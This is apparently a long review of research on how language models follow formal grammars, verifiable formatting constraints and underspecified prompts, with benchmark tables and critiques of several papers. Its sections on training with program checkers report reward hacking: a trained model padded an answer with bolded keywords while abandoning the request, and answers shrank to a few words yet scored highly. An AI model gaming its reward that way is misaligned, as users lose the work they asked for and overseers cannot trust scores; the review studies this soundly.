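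Accuracy fell as the problems grew, so sound shortcuts can't account for most of the decline in tokens. Such shortcuts do sometimes exist. For instance, a model can quickly reject a long string by showing that no string in the language begins with the same symbol. None of these models could have written out the millions of checks that the largest problems may require. The more practical problem is that a user who sees only Yes or No cannot tell whether the model derived the answer or guessed, and the prompt gave the models no option to decline.

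### Why fine-tuning helped ByT5 but not Gemma

To test whether the small Gemma models failed because they misunderstood the prompt, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned both on RELIC problems with the correct answers. They trained on 80% of the data from 100 grammars, validated on the rest, and repeated this with five random seeds for each model, but neither model improved significantly.

ByT5-Large, which is about the same size as the smaller Gemma model, reached a mean accuracy of 97.1% on new regular expressions after similar training on labelled strings. Several differences could explain the contrast:

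- **The work per answer.** A RegSet expression has at most six operators and its strings have at most 15 letters. A RELIC prompt can contain hundreds of rules and a string of 50 symbols. In both cases training taught the model to answer immediately, which leaves no room for a derivation.
- **The number of instructions.** ByT5 trained on 1,000 expressions, and Gemma on at most 100 grammars. String-rewriting models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones. That threshold need not hold for grammars, but 100 is a small number.
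- **The length of training.** ByT5 made 200 passes through its training set and Gemma made five. The researchers stopped there because Gemma's validation loss was starting to rise, so more passes through the same data would probably not have helped.
- **The range of difficulty.** The paper gives only average accuracy after fine-tuning, which could hide an improvement on the smallest grammars.

The first two seem the most important, and one could separate them by training Gemma on a thousand very small grammars with short strings. If it succeeded, the earlier failure would be due to the size of the problems or the lack of variety, and gradually enlarging the grammars would show which. Another approach, which Petty and colleagues suggest, is to train on written derivations instead of bare answers. The existing result shows that labels from 100 grammars were not enough for two small models,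 but it is little evidence of what larger models could learn from better training data.

### Later tests

There appear to be no published RELIC scores for models released in 2026, so its figures describe the models of spring 2025. The closest follow-up comes from two of the same researchers. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, gave models a grammar with paired rules for two invented languages, and asked them to translate a sentence from one to the other. Only an exact match counted. With both languages in the Latin alphabet, the percentages of correct translations were:

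| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 99.2 | 80.0 | 32.5 |
| 106 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 15.0 |
| 826 | 86.3 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| 4,026 | 54.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| 8,026 | 20.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 handled grammars of around 100 rules almost perfectly, on sentences of up to 50 words. This result can't be compared directly with o3's RELIC score, because the task is different and the rules form an orderly grammar with noun phrases and verb phrases, whereas RELIC's rules are random. The grammar sizes also suggest that the larger grammars kept a core of 26 rules and added vocabulary. If so, accuracy fell mainly because the right words were hard to find in a very long list. Consistent with this, GPT-5 most often chose the wrong word, left a word untranslated or omitted one, and changing the word order of the target language made almost no difference.

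One of these experiments also bears on breadth. The researchers varied whether verbs in the source and target languages changed their endings to agree with the subject. When only the target language had such endings, each source verb had several possible translations, and the researchers accepted any of them. When only the source language had them, there was a single correct translation. On the longest sentences, GPT-5 scored 17.6% in the first condition and 17.7% in the second, compared with 87.2% when neither language had such endings. The endings clearly lowered accuracy, but allowing more correct outputs made no visible difference. The conditions differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence against the view that breadth makes instructions harder.

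Models can fail on unfamiliar symbols even when the rules are simple. GPT-5 translated 99.6% of sentences correctly into a language written in Hebrew letters when the grammar had 46 rules, but none when vowel marks were added. Petty and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to produce sequences that resemble their training data, even when the prompt contains the correct spelling.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) compares models across increasingly complex classes of formal language. Accuracy fell with each class and dropped most sharply between context-free and context-sensitive languages. Even the best models, such as o3, had only modest accuracy beyond that point. The paper describes this as a fundamental limitation of language models. But context-sensitive languages are much harder for any known algorithm,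 so we would expect a steep drop from any system with limited computation.

RELIC's Yes/No answers reveal little about where an execution went wrong, and several newer tests break the process into parts. *TempoBench* (2025) asks a model to report every transition as it simulates an automaton described in the prompt. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026) has models write output in an invented language, and scores separately whether the output obeys the grammar, behaves correctly and has the intended meaning. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gives a step-by-step procedure and two numbers to models with about 1.5 billion to more than 100 billion parameters.

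*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), which also uses automata, distinguishes accuracy on a single turn from accuracy over the whole task. If a model carries out each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete a 100-step task correctly only about 37% of the time. A model can therefore usually fail to execute a long instruction even if it interprets every rule correctly.

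### Executing a grammar and running a parser

All these difficulties arise when the model does the work in text. A parser, a program that checks strings against a grammar, can apply the standard method in a few dozen lines of code, and a computer can do ten million simple checks in seconds. RELIC itself used parsing to discard random strings that the grammar turned out to generate. A model that could write and run such a program would still have to copy the grammar and the string correctly and avoid bugs. But the program would do the work that grows with the cube of the string's length, and the amount the model had to write would grow only in proportion to the number of rules and the length of the string.

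The models tested on RELIC could write a program in their answers, and the classification scheme included a category for this, but the prompt gave them no way to run it. RELIC scores therefore measure how reliably a model can execute a long formal instruction by reasoning in text. They probably underestimate what an agent that could run programs would achieve with the same grammar, though no published work appears to compare the two approaches on RELIC. The agent would still have to work in text to follow an instruction that no program can carry out, such as a style guide that depends on judgement.

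## Unseen constraints in natural-language instructions

A program can check many of the smaller requirements that people attach to requests in English, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, although it can't decide whether an essay is persuasive. IFEval and IFBench test language models on such verifiable constraints. IFBench uses types of constraint that IFEval lacks, so a model that does well on IFEval but badly on IFBench may have trouble with unfamiliar instructions, or simply with harder ones.

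### How a program checks the answers

Zhou, Lu and colleagues released IFEval in 2023. Each of its 541 prompts has one to three constraints made from 25 templates. One template is "Your response should contain at most N sentences". A short Python function checks this constraint by counting the sentences in the answer and comparing the total with N.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* adds 58 new types of constraint, some suggested by people who use language models. One requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences, which a program can test by counting statements and questions. The paper's benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts, most of which combine one or two constraints with a real request from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used only requests that were missing from WildChat's public version, and people checked that each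 constraint suited its request.

Both tests have a strict score for the answer as written and a loose score for the answer after the program removes things like an introductory line or bold formatting.

Neither score depends on whether the answer does what the user asked. If someone wants a three-day itinerary for Rome in at most five sentences, "Rome is nice" passes. This matters little while developers only use the checkers to evaluate models built to be helpful, but a great deal once they train models on the results.

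### The gap between the two tests

When IFBench appeared in mid-2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. On IFBench, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they have learned its 25 types of constraint rather than how to follow constraints in general.

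A plausible cause is the practice prompts that developers often generate to improve instruction following. The technical report for one model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes taking the constraints for these prompts from IFEval's list.

### Training with the checkers

A program that checks answers can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFTrain, a set of 29 further constraint types, for this purpose and used it together with the 25 types from IFEval. For most experiments, they made 60,000 to 100,000 prompts by adding constraints to existing requests, leaving out contradictory combinations.

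For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and the programs reward each answer for the constraints it meets. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer's reward r with the other rewards in the group. In its usual form, it calculates

A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

and changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a prompt has one constraint and four of the 16 answers meet it. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 answers fail, the rewards are identical and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

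The main results are for Tülu 3 8B, an open model based on Llama 3.1. Its developers had trained it in stages, first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and finally with program-checked rewards. The new training started from the version after the second stage. All scores are percentages:

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (mathematics) |
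|---|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| After answer pairs | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Finished model | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| After answer pairs and the new constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

The new training raised the IFEval score by 11.1 points and the IFBench score by 19.1. The paper's introduction instead reports rises from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. Those starting scores belong to the finished model, and the tables list 45.9 as the score of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

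Tülu's improvement on IFBench varied by type of constraint. Its accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about individual words, such as using only words with a prime number of letters, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting constraints.

### What helped and what hurt

Models did better on both IFEval and IFBench when their training prompts had up to five or six constraints than when they had up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Training on a larger and more varied set of constraint types also helped, much as string-rewriting models had to be trained on enough different rules before they could apply new ones.

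The numbers inside the constraints also affected scores. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on ranges of numbers that the test did not use. The training prompts might limit an answer to between 20 and 40 sentences, for instance, while the test used limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked at least as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better.

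In another experiment, the researchers left whole categories of constraint out of training. IFEval scores fell most when the model had no practice on length limits or keywords. Leaving out formatting or changes of case (such as writing everything in capitals) made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed at about 89.7%. Evidently a model can learn some kinds of constraint from practice on others, or already knows them, but needs direct practice on the rest.

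The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less on unseen constraints, tested by IFBench, than on familiar ones, tested by IFEval. After further training on the same prompts, the DPO model scored 79.7% on IFEval and the GRPO model scored 89.7%. On IFBench, the DPO model scored 29.3% and the GRPO model 30.6%. The final GRPO model scored 44.6% on IFBench, so other choices in the training recipe made far more difference there.

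The best IFBench scores came from base models given constraint training without first being tuned as assistants. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1% this way, ten points above the Tülu model built on it, although it scored four points lower on IFEval. The base models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning with the better generalisation, but these models also had a different starting point and could write up to 10,240 tokens instead of 2,048.

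### Serving the constraint at the task's expense

The last row of the table also shows that Tülu's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge answers to general requests. Its scores on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning tests changed much less.

Some conflict between task and constraint is unavoidable. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, a recipe that follows the rule will be strange and probably hard to read. Many models write the recipe and neglect the rule. Models that had the constraint training tended to follow the rule and neglect the recipe.

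At worst, they abandoned the task. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should lower its prices, and required at least 972 words, several highlighted passages and certain keywords, including "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model's answer was just the required keywords in bold, repeated many times. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. When GPT-4.1 judged how well answers dealt with the request, ignoring the constraint, it preferred the answers from before the training.

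Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this with a second model that scores the general quality of answers. An answer that met a constraint gained an extra point if its quality score was above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. After 1,100 steps of this training, AlpacaEval 2 was back up to 31.6, IFEval was 86.1 and IFBench was only 30. The paper describes the resulting loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval, but on IFBench about three-quarters of the gain on unseen constraints was lost. Longer training might have recovered some of it.

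### Novelty or difficulty

IFBench is harder than IFEval as well as less familiar, so low IFBench scores alone do not show that models overfit to IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging constraints. A person new to both tests would find it much easier to write at most ten sentences than to alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. One IFBench item requires a list of the European capitals north of 45 degrees latitude, sorted by latitude, and a model could fail it through poor knowledge of geography.

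Score differences within IFBench also suggest that difficulty affects performance. None of its constraint types occurs in IFEval, yet before the new training Tülu met 45.3% of the counting constraints and 7.0% of the word constraints. Some types may resemble familiar constraints more than others, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A second version of IFBench gives the model an answer to the request and asks it to rewrite that answer to meet the constraint. On this version Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7% after constraint training, compared with 45.9% when it had to do the task and meet the constraint together. The types of constraint were just as unfamiliar in both. (A version of Qwen trained straight from pretraining did slightly worse at rewriting, so this doesn't hold for every model.)

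RegSet had a matched hard training set, which showed how much of the model's failure came from lack of practice. IFBench has no equivalent because nobody in this study trained a model on the 58 test constraints to see what score it could reach with practice. The nearest substitutes are the experiments with number ranges and missing categories. Each compared different training sets on the same test, so the difficulty stayed fixed and only familiarity changed. These experiments are better evidence of overfitting than the headline gap, but they used IFEval's constraints, so they test fairly small departures from the training set.

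The test was also unchanged when the score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, so some of the original failure must have been due to a lack of suitable practice. But that practice was closer to the test than the word "unseen" suggests. IFTrain and IFBench both include a constraint that requires a given keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence, in practically identical wording, although the paper describes the two sets as not overlapping. Other pairs are similar. The model must write one palindrome in IFTrain and ten in IFBench, and it must copy a span of text by counting characters in IFTrain and words in IFBench.

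One shared type out of 58 can't explain a gain of 19 points, but the researchers designed IFTrain to cover skills that models lacked, such as copying and counting. The result is therefore good evidence that practice transfers between related constraints, but weaker evidence that a model can learn to follow any new requirement.

### Training on reasoning and on a model's own judgements

Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, report that their training method, RAIF, does not overfit to IFEval. They trained models on mathematics problems and about 13,000 complex instructions. Programs checked some of the instructions' constraints, and a language model judged others, such as whether an answer adopts a certain tone. The model being trained learns from a prompt only if its reasoning leads to an answer at least as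 good as one it writes without reasoning. It also learns to imitate solutions from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model.

RAIF improved all six models tested on IFBench by between 1.3 and 6.3 points. None averaged above 32.1%, so the gains were modest and started from a low base. RAIF also did little for some models on IFEval itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 72.8% to 70.1%, so it is unlikely to have overfit to that test.

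Qin and colleagues contrast their result with Tülu 3, which they say got worse on IFBench after its final round of reward training, but the table above shows its score rising from 25.5% to 28.9%. Still, both groups found that reinforcement learning can improve performance on new constraints, and both attribute this partly to varied training data.

Findings on reasoning seem to differ. Qin and colleagues found that asking a model to reason before answering changed IFBench scores by −2.1, 0.0 and +2.4 points for three models that had not been trained to reason. These models mostly paraphrased the instruction instead of working out how to satisfy it. The models that did well in the IFBench experiments had learned to reason while being rewarded for meeting constraints, so reasoning may help only after this kind of training.

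Judging constraints that no program can check usually requires a stronger model or human labels. Ren, He and colleagues (2025) avoid both in *Instructions are all you need*. They add constraints to a request one at a time and have the model answer each version. They label the answer written just after a constraint was added as satisfying it, and the one written just before as failing it. They then train a small judge on these pairs and use it to supply rewards alongside the usual checking programs.

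The researchers tested eight models on three benchmarks with constraints like those in training and five with different ones, though not on IFBench. The median gain was 9.0 points on IFEval and about 2.5 points on the four unfamiliar benchmarks with percentage scores. Some individual gains were larger, including 9.6 points for one 14-billion-parameter model on a test of long conversations. The smaller typical gain fits the idea that training helps less with unfamiliar constraints, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and scoring.

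This training did not greatly reduce general ability. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same method, reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 52.0% on six reasoning and knowledge tests both before and after training. The training set also included over 6,000 mathematics and science problems, which probably helped. The paper does not report results on AlpacaEval, the test on which Tülu's score fell.

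### Putting the task into the reward

The models that repeated keywords earned full rewards because the checkers didn't test whether they had done the task. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward depend on the task as well. Each LIFT prompt asks for a document on a topic, usually with an outline, and attaches constraints to particular sections. For example, a section on the history of the ice hockey world championships might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the event began. Programs check the first two requirements, and a language model judges the third. An answer that meets the formatting requirements but doesn't discuss ice hockey earns very little reward.

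The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on either IFTrain or their own training set, LIFT-Train, for 180 steps. The scores, as percentages, were:

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

The 16-point gain on IFBench independently confirms that IFTrain works. IFBench's designers call the benchmark out-of-domain, but Goldstein and colleagues class it as in-distribution for IFTrain because they regard IFTrain as an imitation of IFBench's constraints. The gain can therefore count either as generalisation to new constraints or as the result of training on similar ones.

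AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are more neutral tests. They use complex instructions written by people, and a language model does at least some of the marking. Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that IFTrain lowered both scores and LIFT-Train raised them. But no change is larger than 1.8 points and the table gives no margins of error, so it is safer to conclude that neither training set helped much outside its own kind of task. LIFT-Train's 40-point gain on its own benchmark barely carried over to any of the others.

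The evidence about reward hacking is much stronger. During training on IFTrain, the median length of the model's answers to new prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 at step 180 and 18 at step 390. By then, 38% of the answers had a high reward and fewer than 30 words. On LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and the researchers found no short answers with high rewards.

Documents with outlines naturally need longer answers, so the researchers also trained a model on LIFT prompts without outlines, which look more like IFTrain's. Its answers did not collapse either. The prompts' topics still differed from IFTrain's, but rewarding the content is the most likely explanation.

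Goldstein and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on prompts with outlines, without outlines, or both. This design measures transfer better than comparing two separate tests. On prompts without outlines, the model scored 60.4% before training, 80.5% after training only on prompts with outlines, and 89.6% after training on both. Training only on prompts with outlines therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from training on both. When the model was trained only on prompts without outlines and tested on prompts with them, the proportion was a little under half. Because the constraint types were the same throughout, the experiment measures transfer to a new arrangement of familiar requirements and provides less evidence about transfer to new types of requirement.

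### Scores in 2026

The best models now do far better on IFBench than any of the figures above. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis lists xAI's Grok 4.3 at 83.3%, and Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports that frontier models are close to perfect on IFEval, so the gap between the two tests has narrowed considerably but has not closed.

It is also no longer clear what the remaining gap measures. IFBench's constraints and checkers have been public since 2025, so developers could have generated practice prompts from them, as they did from IFEval's. The scores don't show whether they did. If they did, a model's 83% would partly reflect familiarity with the constraints, and its remaining errors would mostly be due to the constraints' difficulty.

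Models can fail to follow even familiar kinds of constraints, which make up most of LIFT-Bench. Examples are the language of the text, the use of capitals and the number of times a keyword appears. GPT-5.5 averaged 96% when each constraint applied to a single section, but 71% when there was no outline and the constraints applied to the whole answer. None of the 17 models exceeded 85% without an outline. Those prompts had far fewer constraints, so the number of constraints can't explain the lower scores. Incompatible constraints may be part of the reason, since the program that generated the prompts did not check for them.

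Adding constraints lowers the pass rate when they all apply to the same answer. In *ComplexIF*, which uses conversations of several turns, most models pass about a third as often with three constraints as with one. A model that passes 16% of the time with one constraint passes about 5% of the time with three, and a model that starts at 41% falls to about 14%. If models met each constraint independently and with the same probability, the rates with three would be 0.16³, or 0.4%, and 0.41³, or 7%. Successes therefore tend to occur together, presumably because some prompts are easy in every respect. Pyatkin and colleagues similarly found that five models mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the instructions, though models with similar training could also share the same gaps.

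### Unfamiliar wordings

A few years ago, researchers had reason to doubt that models used the text of an instruction at all. Webson and Pavlick (2022), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, found that models often learned a task from a few examples just as quickly with an irrelevant or misleading instruction as with a good one. A year later, Sun and colleagues' results on unfamiliar wordings raised a similar doubt. IFBench scores above 80% show that current models make at least some use of the text, because an answer would rarely meet such constraints by accident. The scores don't show that a model would do equally well if the same constraint were phrased differently, a weakness that later work on "cousin prompts" examines. IFBench and LIFT both word each type of constraint in one fixed way. Goldstein and colleagues tried having a language model rewrite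 the opening of their prompts to sound more natural, but they kept the original templates because the model sometimes obeyed the constraints instead, returning a request written entirely in capitals or in German with emoji.

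## Prompts with requirements left out

IFBench and LIFT state every requirement in the prompt, so a model that fails had the information it needed. Everyday prompts leave many requirements out, like the travel-assistant prompt that never mentions visas. Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet unstated requirements, and how much stating them helps.

### Ten requirements out of twenty

The researchers chose three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining pieces of code. For each task, they compiled 20 requirements that a developer might have. About a third came from prompts published by companies and developers. The others were generated with GPT-4o, either from a list of ways an answer could go wrong or from an analysis of smaller models' mistakes. Three people marked the requirements they considered important, and the researchers kept any that at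 least one person had marked.

Each test prompt consists of a one-line task description and 10 of the 20 requirements. The researchers arranged the requirements in a circle and started each prompt's selection at a different point, so every requirement appears in half the prompts and is missing from the other half. Because every prompt has 10 requirements, differences in length don't distort the comparison.

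A short program or a language model then checks each answer against all 20 requirements, including those the prompt omits. A person reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them on average.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met requirements 22.6% less often, on average, when the prompt didn't state them. For one combination the drop was 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their answers. The share varied greatly by type:

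| Type of requirement | Number of requirements | Met without being stated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 70.7 |
| Content | 45 | 39.9 |
| Style | 10 | 32.0 |
| Applies to every answer | 36 | 53.2 |
| Conditional (applies only in some cases) | 24 | 22.9 |
| Taken from published prompts | 21 | 65.2 |
| Suggested by brainstorming | 14 | 40.0 |
| Suggested by smaller models' mistakes | 25 | 21.5 |

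The high score for format comes from only five requirements, such as avoiding special characters. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers train models to follow such widely shared preferences by default.

Conditional requirements are harder to anticipate. For example, a travel assistant should warn about the weather only if it threatens the user's plans. The checkers automatically pass an answer when the condition doesn't apply, so if weather matters for a fifth of trips, an assistant that never mentions it still scores 80%. The models must therefore do considerably worse when the condition does apply than their average accuracy suggests.

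The overall figure of 41.1% depends on how the researchers compiled the list. They derived 25 requirements from the mistakes of other models, so it isn't surprising that models often missed them. A list drawn only from published prompts would have given about 65%. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the figure was 25.1%. Checker errors can also lower these figures, because an occasional wrong verdict can push a requirement that a model always meets below the 98% threshold.

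Yang and colleagues describe the models as guessing these requirements, but a guess can simply be a default behaviour that happens to suit the developer. The models may also infer some requirements, since o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the three, met 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama. But this is a single comparison, and the two models differ in many other ways.

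### Defaults that change

Developers have no reason to state a requirement that a model already meets by default, but the default can change when the model is updated. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 to test the effect of moving the same prompt to a newer model. Most scores stayed about the same or improved, but scores fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce product descriptions that a reader could skim.

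Large falls were still uncommon, but a developer is unlikely to notice them. Suppose a requirement is relevant to a proportion r of inputs, the model violates it in a proportion v of those, and the developer notices a proportion n of the violations. To have a probability p of finding the problem, the developer has to read

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − r × v × n)

answers. If the requirement is relevant to 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time and the developer notices every violation, a 95% chance of finding the problem takes 29 answers. The developer would have to read a new set after every update.

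*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why omissions are harder to spot than ambiguities. A careful reader can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its text. When a request omits a fact, the text gives no sign that it is missing, and the model may silently assume a value.

Running the same prompt several times doesn't reliably reveal an omission either. Some tools generate several programs from one description and treat the description as underspecified if the programs behave differently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this idea with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3, using incomplete versions of problems from three coding benchmarks. The models often used the same wrong interpretation every time. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that behaviour on unstated requirements is unstable across prompts and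 model versions, because a default that is stable for one model and prompt can still change when either is replaced.

### Why stating everything also fails

Writing down every requirement may not fully solve the problem, because models can become less accurate as the list grows. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 prompts with 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. With one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell as requirements were added, and with 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama met 79.7%. On average, GPT-4o missed nearly three of the 19 requirements per answer, and Llama missed nearly four.

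Some requirements conflict. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5%. For instance, asking for a code explanation that a beginner can follow made models less likely to describe error handling or software dependencies. No model could fully satisfy two mutually exclusive requirements, so part of the decline does not measure how well models follow instructions.

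Yang and colleagues attribute the other losses to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once. With the longer list, GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%, although this requirement doesn't obviously conflict with the others. The 500-word limit on code explanations may also contribute, because most of the other requirements ask for more content, such as edge cases, side effects, possible applications and a worked example. Any two of these fit easily within 500 words, but all of them together may not, so comparing requirements in pairs could miss the conflict.

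Models seem to meet more of a developer's requirements when the prompt states them all than when it leaves some out at random, so the paper's term for stating everything, an "anti-pattern", is too strong if random omission is the alternative. In the health and lesson-planning tasks, models met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones, or about 72% of the whole list when the prompt stated half of it. When the prompt stated 19 requirements, models met 78.5% of them. This comparison is rough because the two experiments may not have used the same models.

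Including a well-chosen subset of the requirements in a prompt can work better than including all of them. A search program tried nine combinations of requirements for each of 60 prompts and kept the one that met the most requirements, stated or not. The chosen combinations left out about half the requirements and raised Llama's average accuracy from 79.7% to 83.5%. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, where accuracy rose by 8.7 points, compared with 1.9 for code explanations and 0.7 for travel advice. To use this method, a developer must already have a full list of requirements and a checker for each, which people who write underspecified prompts usually lack.

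These results suggest that less precise instructions are not always harder to follow. The models followed each requirement less reliably when a prompt had 19 requirements than when it had one. The more precise prompts were harder to satisfy as written, but they generally produced answers closer to what the developer wanted.

### Short prompts for classifying text

Underspecification can also affect how researchers measure models. Many studies have found that small changes to a prompt cause large changes in accuracy. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) point out that many of these studies used prompts that barely describe the task. One such prompt gives a film review followed by the words "Overall, my feedback to the film is". The experimenter wants the model to continue with "positive" or "negative", but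 the prompt doesn't include that instruction.

The researchers compared ten minimal prompts of this kind with ten instruction prompts, which name the task and usually list the permitted answers. The tasks were judging film reviews, sorting news stories into four topics and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers tested three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version.

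They also scored every prompt in two ways. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a numerical score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. One method compares the probabilities of the permitted answers and takes the highest, even if the model would actually have written something else. The other lets the model write up to 50 tokens and searches the text for exactly one permitted answer. For the base models on film reviews, the accuracies (in per cent) were:

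| Model and scoring method | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing probabilities | 69.2 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, searching the text | 4.1 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, comparing probabilities | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, searching the text | 1.2 | 64.3 |

The scores of 4.1% and 1.2% are far below the 50% that guessing between the two labels would give, because the models rarely wrote either label. "My feedback to the film is that the acting was superb" is a reasonable continuation, but it counts as wrong under this method.

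The same problem appears in the probabilities. Llama 3.1 gave "positive" and "negative" an average combined probability of about 2.5% with minimal prompts and about 53% with instruction prompts. Comparing the labels can still work much better than picking at random when their probabilities are this low, although Pecher and colleagues warn that it may be little better. In their own results with minimal prompts, Llama 3.2 gave the two labels a combined probability of less than 1%, but the more probable label was correct 82.6% of the time.

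Low label probabilities tend to indicate a poor prompt. In every combination of model, task and prompt type, the prompts that gave the labels above-average probabilities also had higher accuracy. The correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.76 for Llama 3.1, 0.53 for Llama 3.2 and 0.34 for Llama 2.

Instruction prompts did not always help. On news topics, all the base models did worse with them when the researchers compared probabilities, though Llama 3.1 wrote the correct topic far more often (50.8% of the time, up from 3.5% with minimal prompts). Adding two labelled examples per topic to the minimal prompts raised the 3.5% to 74.3%. Examples show the model which labels to use, so they can supply the missing information without describing the task.

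### What the models represent internally

Pecher and colleagues also used linear probes to look for the answers inside the models. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to predict something from the numbers in one of a transformer's layers. The researchers recorded these numbers for a set of labelled texts, trained a separate probe on each layer to predict the correct label, and tested the probes on new texts.

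Probes on the middle layers were highly accurate for both types of prompt, and only slightly less accurate than when the prompt included examples. Accuracy peaked at around layer 20, then fell to chance in the last layers. Llama 2's results were less regular, and its probes stayed near chance on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers conclude that underspecification hardly affects the model's internal processing and mainly disrupts the final layers. On this view, the model can do the task but fails to produce the answer in the required form.

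The high accuracy in the middle layers supports part of this conclusion. A model whose output was wrong had often represented whether the review was favourable, so it had understood the review, but this doesn't show that it had understood the task. The experimenter trained the probe on hundreds or thousands of texts labelled for the relevant distinction, whereas the minimal prompt didn't specify that distinction. Another probe might find the film's genre in the same layer, although nobody had asked for it. To show that the model had identified the task, the researchers would need to compare how strongly it represents the requested property and other properties of the same text.

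The fall in the last layers is also hard to interpret. A transformer calculates its logits from the last layer by rescaling the numbers and taking weighted sums. A linear formula can therefore recover the comparison between "positive" and "negative" from that layer, and for Llama 3.1 this comparison was right 69% to 85% of the time. If a probe on the same numbers performs at chance, the information must still be there, and the problem is probably how the researchers trained the probe.

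A simpler account fits the results better. The models extracted the sentiment of the review, and it still affected the relative probabilities of the two labels at the output. But the minimal prompt didn't specify that the answer had to be one of those two words, so the models could fail to give a label without losing any information between the middle and final layers. All the evidence comes from fairly small Llama models, so this account may not apply to larger ones.

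### An early comparison with people

In the X-or-Y experiment, part of Tamkin and colleagues' 2022 benchmark AmbiBench, the instruction either named the deciding feature or replaced it with "[category withheld]". Using the invented word "wug" in place of "[category withheld]" made no noticeable difference to the models they checked.

People did better than most of the models when the instruction named the feature, but the human groups were small. The informative instruction was given to 33 people and the uninformative one to 51. Each person answered one question, so only five or six people answered a question about each feature with the informative instruction.

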